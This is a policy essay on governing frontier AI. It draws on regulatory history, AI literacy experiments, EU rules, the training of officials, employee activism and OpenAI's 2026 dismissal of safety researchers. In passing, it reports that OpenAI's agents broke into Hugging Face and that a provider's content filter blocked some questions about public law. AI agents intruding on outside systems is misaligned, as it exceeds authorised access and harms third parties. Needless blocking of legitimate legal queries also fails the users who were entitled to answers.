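Frontier AI most closely resembles leaded fuel in having a small number of producers. But a refiner can end its supply of leaded fuel by no longer adding lead, while a developer can't take back model weights it has already published. A rule on frontier AI would therefore have to apply before release.

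The danger from an AI model is harder to measure than the harm from leaded gasoline. A gram of lead from one refinery is as harmful as a gram from another, so the EPA could set a limit and even let refiners trade credits. Regulators can count the computing power used in training, but two models trained with the same amount may pose very different dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a review which found that many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general ability. For now, officials can more easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised than whether its model is safe.

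The lack of substitutes matters most for strict rules. Chemists could design a chlorine-free refrigerant that still kept food cold, but a model's dangerous abilities are often the same as its useful ones. The skill of finding weaknesses in software, for example, can help someone repair it or attack it. A ban on the most capable models would take something valuable from their users, who might resist as drivers resisted the seat belt interlock. Rules that require audits and incident reports can work without a substitute. Dugoua's results also suggest that a modest but binding rule can lead companies to invent what a stricter rule would need, such as better safeguards. But chemists in 1987 already knew which kinds of molecule to try, and AI researchers have no equally clear list of options.

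Some AI companies could gain from regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a developer that already gives outside evaluators access is like the refiners that had already bought new equipment. Voluntary commitments could therefore create support for later rules, if they are expensive to keep. Other developers have more to lose, and the president of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future.

Governments can pass AI rules without a catastrophe happening first. The United States banned most CFC aerosols when ozone loss was still a theory, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Foreign competition may be a greater obstacle. DuPont accepted limits that also bound its European rivals, and customs officers could stop CFC shipments from countries outside the treaty. Customs officers can't stop people from using a foreign AI model over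 the internet, but they can stop shipments of AI chips, so export controls are the closest equivalent to the treaty's trade restrictions. The US bureau that enforces those controls is short of money.

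## What could education and norms do about frontier AI?

Each driver decides whether to wear a seat belt, but only a few companies decide how to build and test frontier models. Teaching people to use AI sensibly may protect them from fraud or bad advice, but it can't directly make a frontier model safer. Education and norms could still help indirectly if informed voters demand better rules, officials learn enough to write and enforce them, or engineers refuse to cut corners on safety.

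### What AI literacy lessons change

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lesson changes what people do as well as what they say they know. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or to play a game as a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, chose between replies and learned how a model can use emotional appeals to persuade. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

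People who played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people who watched the video. If 50 in 100 people gave in after the video, about 37 would give in after the game, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 to almost 50. The chatbots made their requests soon after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Resisting also isn't always good judgement, since one chatbot was raising money for Save the Children. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

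Lessons like this may need repeating. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes that the effects of similar teaching against misinformation start to wear off after about 13 days. It also describes courses in which students at first accepted AI's answers uncritically but were checking the important ones by the end. These are a teacher's observations, without a control group, and the paper says a proper test would need a randomised trial with a later check on behaviour.

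Studies also disagree about whether people who know more about AI rely on it more, partly because they measure knowledge differently. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly relied on AI more. Research that tested people's knowledge found that those who knew less were more receptive to AI. Self-ratings may partly measure confidence, and self-reports can be inaccurate, as when drivers in Milwaukee overstated how often they wore seat belts.

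*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that AI literacy makes trust more accurate without necessarily increasing it. Beginners tend to reject AI's advice outright, people with moderate knowledge are best at judging when to rely on it, and very heavy users may trust it too much. In one survey, teachers who understood AI better saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern. An educated public therefore may not always agree with advocates of strict rules.

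### What people notice when they read an AI bill

These studies tested how people use AI. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how people judge laws about it. They built a system that holds 3,653 versions of AI laws, bills and strategies, and answers questions about them with links to the relevant passages. They then asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 to interpret a New York law on how public bodies use software in employment decisions and a North Carolina bill to license chatbots that handle health information. Participants read each text alone for three minutes, explored it with the AI for nine, and then discussed it aloud with the AI hidden.

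When the researchers asked participants what they would change, few objected on ideological grounds, and most asked how the rules would work. One asked what would happen to people's data after a 60-day retention period, and another asked what "AI" meant in the employment law. A third saw nothing in that law that "makes sure that this is being followed". Experienced lobbyists also ask about definitions and enforcement, and the definition of a reportable incident was one of the main things developers gained in California and New York.

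The study can't show how much the AI helped, because no participant did the task without it. Six of the 24 participants took part in pilot sessions, before the researchers had settled the procedure. Most of the 24 already used AI often, and the sessions lasted only about 55 minutes. Both texts are also about uses of AI, which are easier to picture than a rule on how a company tests an unreleased model.

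Participants seldom opened the passages that the AI cited, although the citations made some of them trust it more. One participant praised the citations for making it possible to cross-check the sources, then admitted to not having checked any. The AI's suggested follow-up questions also influenced what people looked into, including the question about the 60 days. This reliance on the AI would be a problem if a company could influence how its model explained a bill that would regulate the company. AI-Voyager runs on commercial models, and during technical tests a provider's content filter blocked four of 360 questions about public law.

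Few voters would spend most of an hour on two bills, for the reasons Olson gave. Such a system would probably be more useful to local journalists, advocacy groups and legislators' staff, who read bills on other people's behalf. It might help them notice a weakened definition before the final vote, but they would still need a way to make legislators listen.

### Europe's literacy duty and school programmes

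The EU has made AI literacy a legal duty, though mainly for workplaces. Article 4 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had enough AI literacy. The duty began in February 2025, but Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* explains that national authorities were to start supervising it only in August 2026.

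Lawmakers softened the duty just before that supervision began. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed removing the direct duty and that the Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

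The change is smaller than it looks, because the old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts. Under either version, a bank that used AI to sort job applications would train its recruiters to spot the system's mistakes. Neither version requires the bank to teach them how to judge a proposed AI law, although the original Act's preamble linked literacy to "democratic control". The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the Parliament also wanted governments to support literacy in the wider population, but the final Article 4 does not include this.

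Schools and public courses reach more people, but their organisers mostly report how many take part. Finland's free online course *Elements of AI*, which the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018, has attracted more than a million people worldwide. In 2025 Estonia began giving about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to AI tools and training their teachers, in partnership with technology companies. Neither figure shows what people learned or whether the teaching changed their views on policy. The OECD plans to include AI literacy in its 2029 tests of 15-year-olds, which should allow better comparisons between countries.

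### Who teaches the officials?

Officials are few enough to train quickly, and what they know can directly affect a rule. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. An official without technical training might record that figure without questioning it, but one with training would ask who wrote the requests and whether anyone had tried to trick the model by rewording them.

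The United States has tried several ways of giving lawmakers and officials technical knowledge. From the 1970s Congress had its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year by the time Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A 2022 law required the White House budget office to create AI training for officials who buy technology. Much of the technical help in congressional offices now comes from fellows, who are experts paid by an outside organisation to work there for a year or so.

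The funding of AI fellows is controversial. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Critics worried that the Horizon fellows would focus on catastrophic risks and neglect other dangers, such as discrimination.

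There is little direct evidence on whether these fellows change AI policy, but a study of American judges suggests that sponsored teaching can have lasting effects. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), examined a short economics course that many federal judges attended from the 1970s on, funded by businesses and conservative foundations. After attending, judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. The lecturers included economists of different political views, so a course can move its students in a direction its sponsors like without being crude propaganda.

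Technical training can make officials less dependent on companies for facts but more inclined to adopt their outlook. The prospect of a job at a frontier developer, which can pay far more than a government, adds to the problem. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, had previously worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. Governments lose expertise through moves like this, although people also move the other way and bring knowledge of the companies.

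Training officials to use AI doesn't teach them to audit the companies that provide it. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its chatbot to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, along with introductory training, and Anthropic made a similar offer. The training may save officials time, but agencies that come to rely on a product may find it harder to act against its maker. Permanent technical posts paid from public funds avoid this conflict of interest, as long as legislators keep funding them.

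### Promises, open letters and resignations

The norms of engineers and researchers could affect frontier development most directly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had changed the company's conduct without any law, but nothing prevented its managers from reversing the decision later.

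Promises that companies make together have a similar weakness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. Several missed the February 2025 deadline and suffered no obvious penalty. The promises were still useful, because they gave lawmakers a practice to write into law. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks.

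Open letters have had less effect on what companies build. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading developer paused in response. Narrower requests have had more effect. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI soon gave up the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff report dangers anonymously and without retaliation.

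Resignations can also influence politicians. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that his warning drew a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier ones from AI companies' staff, and that some Republicans joined Democrats in calling for new rules. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Coxon was due to testify in October before New York's city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

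The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) probably overstates the effect of Coxon's letter, which drew more than 100 million views, by crediting it with bringing three senators behind the same bill. Senator Ted Cruz did mention a bill that week that he was working on with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had already discussed the bill with Reuters in July, and by his account the work was not new even then. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that month, which gave lawmakers another reason to act. The letter may have made the bill more urgent, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

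### The dismissals at OpenAI

Coxon spoke out after deciding to leave the industry. Employees who want to stay take a greater risk, as became clear when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

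OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish the details.

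The researchers dispute this. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that it had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

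*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats to Sam Altman that gives another account of the evidence. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to protect a private conversation, so the setting proves little by itself. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

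The public can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect some information, since details of its security could help attackers. Even if that reason applied here, the company might have punished these employees more harshly because their work was inconvenient. The three said in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company.

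The dismissals could weaken the norm of speaking up even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and may talk to them less. A written list of what staff may share with evaluators would reduce that uncertainty. The law offers little help because California's whistleblower clause covers reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

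An engineer who speaks up may still change nothing. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Lessig described the same pattern at Facebook.

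### What scientists achieved at Asilomar

Molecular biologists have shown that a professional norm can hold for a while without a law. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

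About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide when the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned that scientists might be liable for accidents, which apparently encouraged agreement.

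The short voluntary stage ended in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. Universities had to set up safety committees, and a scientist who broke the guidelines could lose federal funding. The first serious breach came within a year, when researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without the required approval.

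The guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no NIH money, but some local governments passed rules that did. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, the city council appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. In 1977 the city made the rules binding on everyone within its limits, including companies. This is one of the best examples of what public education can do for regulation, and the city only had to teach a small group thoroughly.

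Congress considered more than a dozen bills on this research in the late 1970s and passed none. Many scientists lobbied against them, arguing that the danger was smaller than they had first feared. Later evidence supported them, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. But the scientists had also preferred to govern themselves, a little like industries that offer voluntary codes to avoid legislation.

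Several conditions that helped at Asilomar are missing in frontier AI. Most of the biologists worked at universities, published their methods, and depended on a few public funders that could punish them. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and biologists who paused for some months risked little more than being beaten to publication. Frontier developers work largely in secret and raise their own money, and a developer that paused could lose billions of dollars in sales if its rivals kept going. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, but no funder made following them a condition of its money.

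Governments could recreate some of the pressure that the NIH applied by, for instance, buying AI services only from developers that protect staff who talk to evaluators. This wouldn't force developers to comply, but those that broke their promises would lose government sales.

### Is education too slow, or a substitute for rules?

The most obvious objection is that education takes years, while developers release new frontier models every few months. A 15-year-old who began AI lessons in 2026 could not vote until 2029. This is a strong argument against waiting for school programmes before passing laws. The history of seat belts also supports passing laws first, since the norm of wearing them mostly followed the law. The objection is weaker against training officials, because a regulator can teach 50 inspectors in a few months. Courses that teach people to question safety claims also go out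 of date more slowly than courses that explain a particular model.

Critics also say that education makes individuals responsible for problems that companies create. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022) that behavioural scientists had concentrated on changing individuals when they should have tried to change the system, and that companies had encouraged this. A pensioner who is taught to spot cloned voices, for example, is expected to defend herself against a tool that someone else built and sold. She may need the lesson anyway, because criminals already use such tools. But it gives her no influence over how developers test their models, so a government can't count it as a policy on frontier development.

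Small measures can also reduce support for stronger ones. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less likely to favour the tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default. The effect shrank when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve. Nobody has shown that AI literacy programmes affect support for AI rules this way, but as a precaution governments could say plainly what those programmes can't do.

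Companies have a motive to leave that unsaid. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to put $23 million into an American academy that trains teachers to use AI. The companies may want to help teachers, win customers, improve their reputations or all three, and there is no evidence that they offered the money in exchange for weaker rules. But given the examples of carmakers, brewers and tobacco companies, legislators should not treat such courses as an alternative to a bill. They can accept the courses, still pass the bill, and ask people with no stake in the company to decide what the courses teach.
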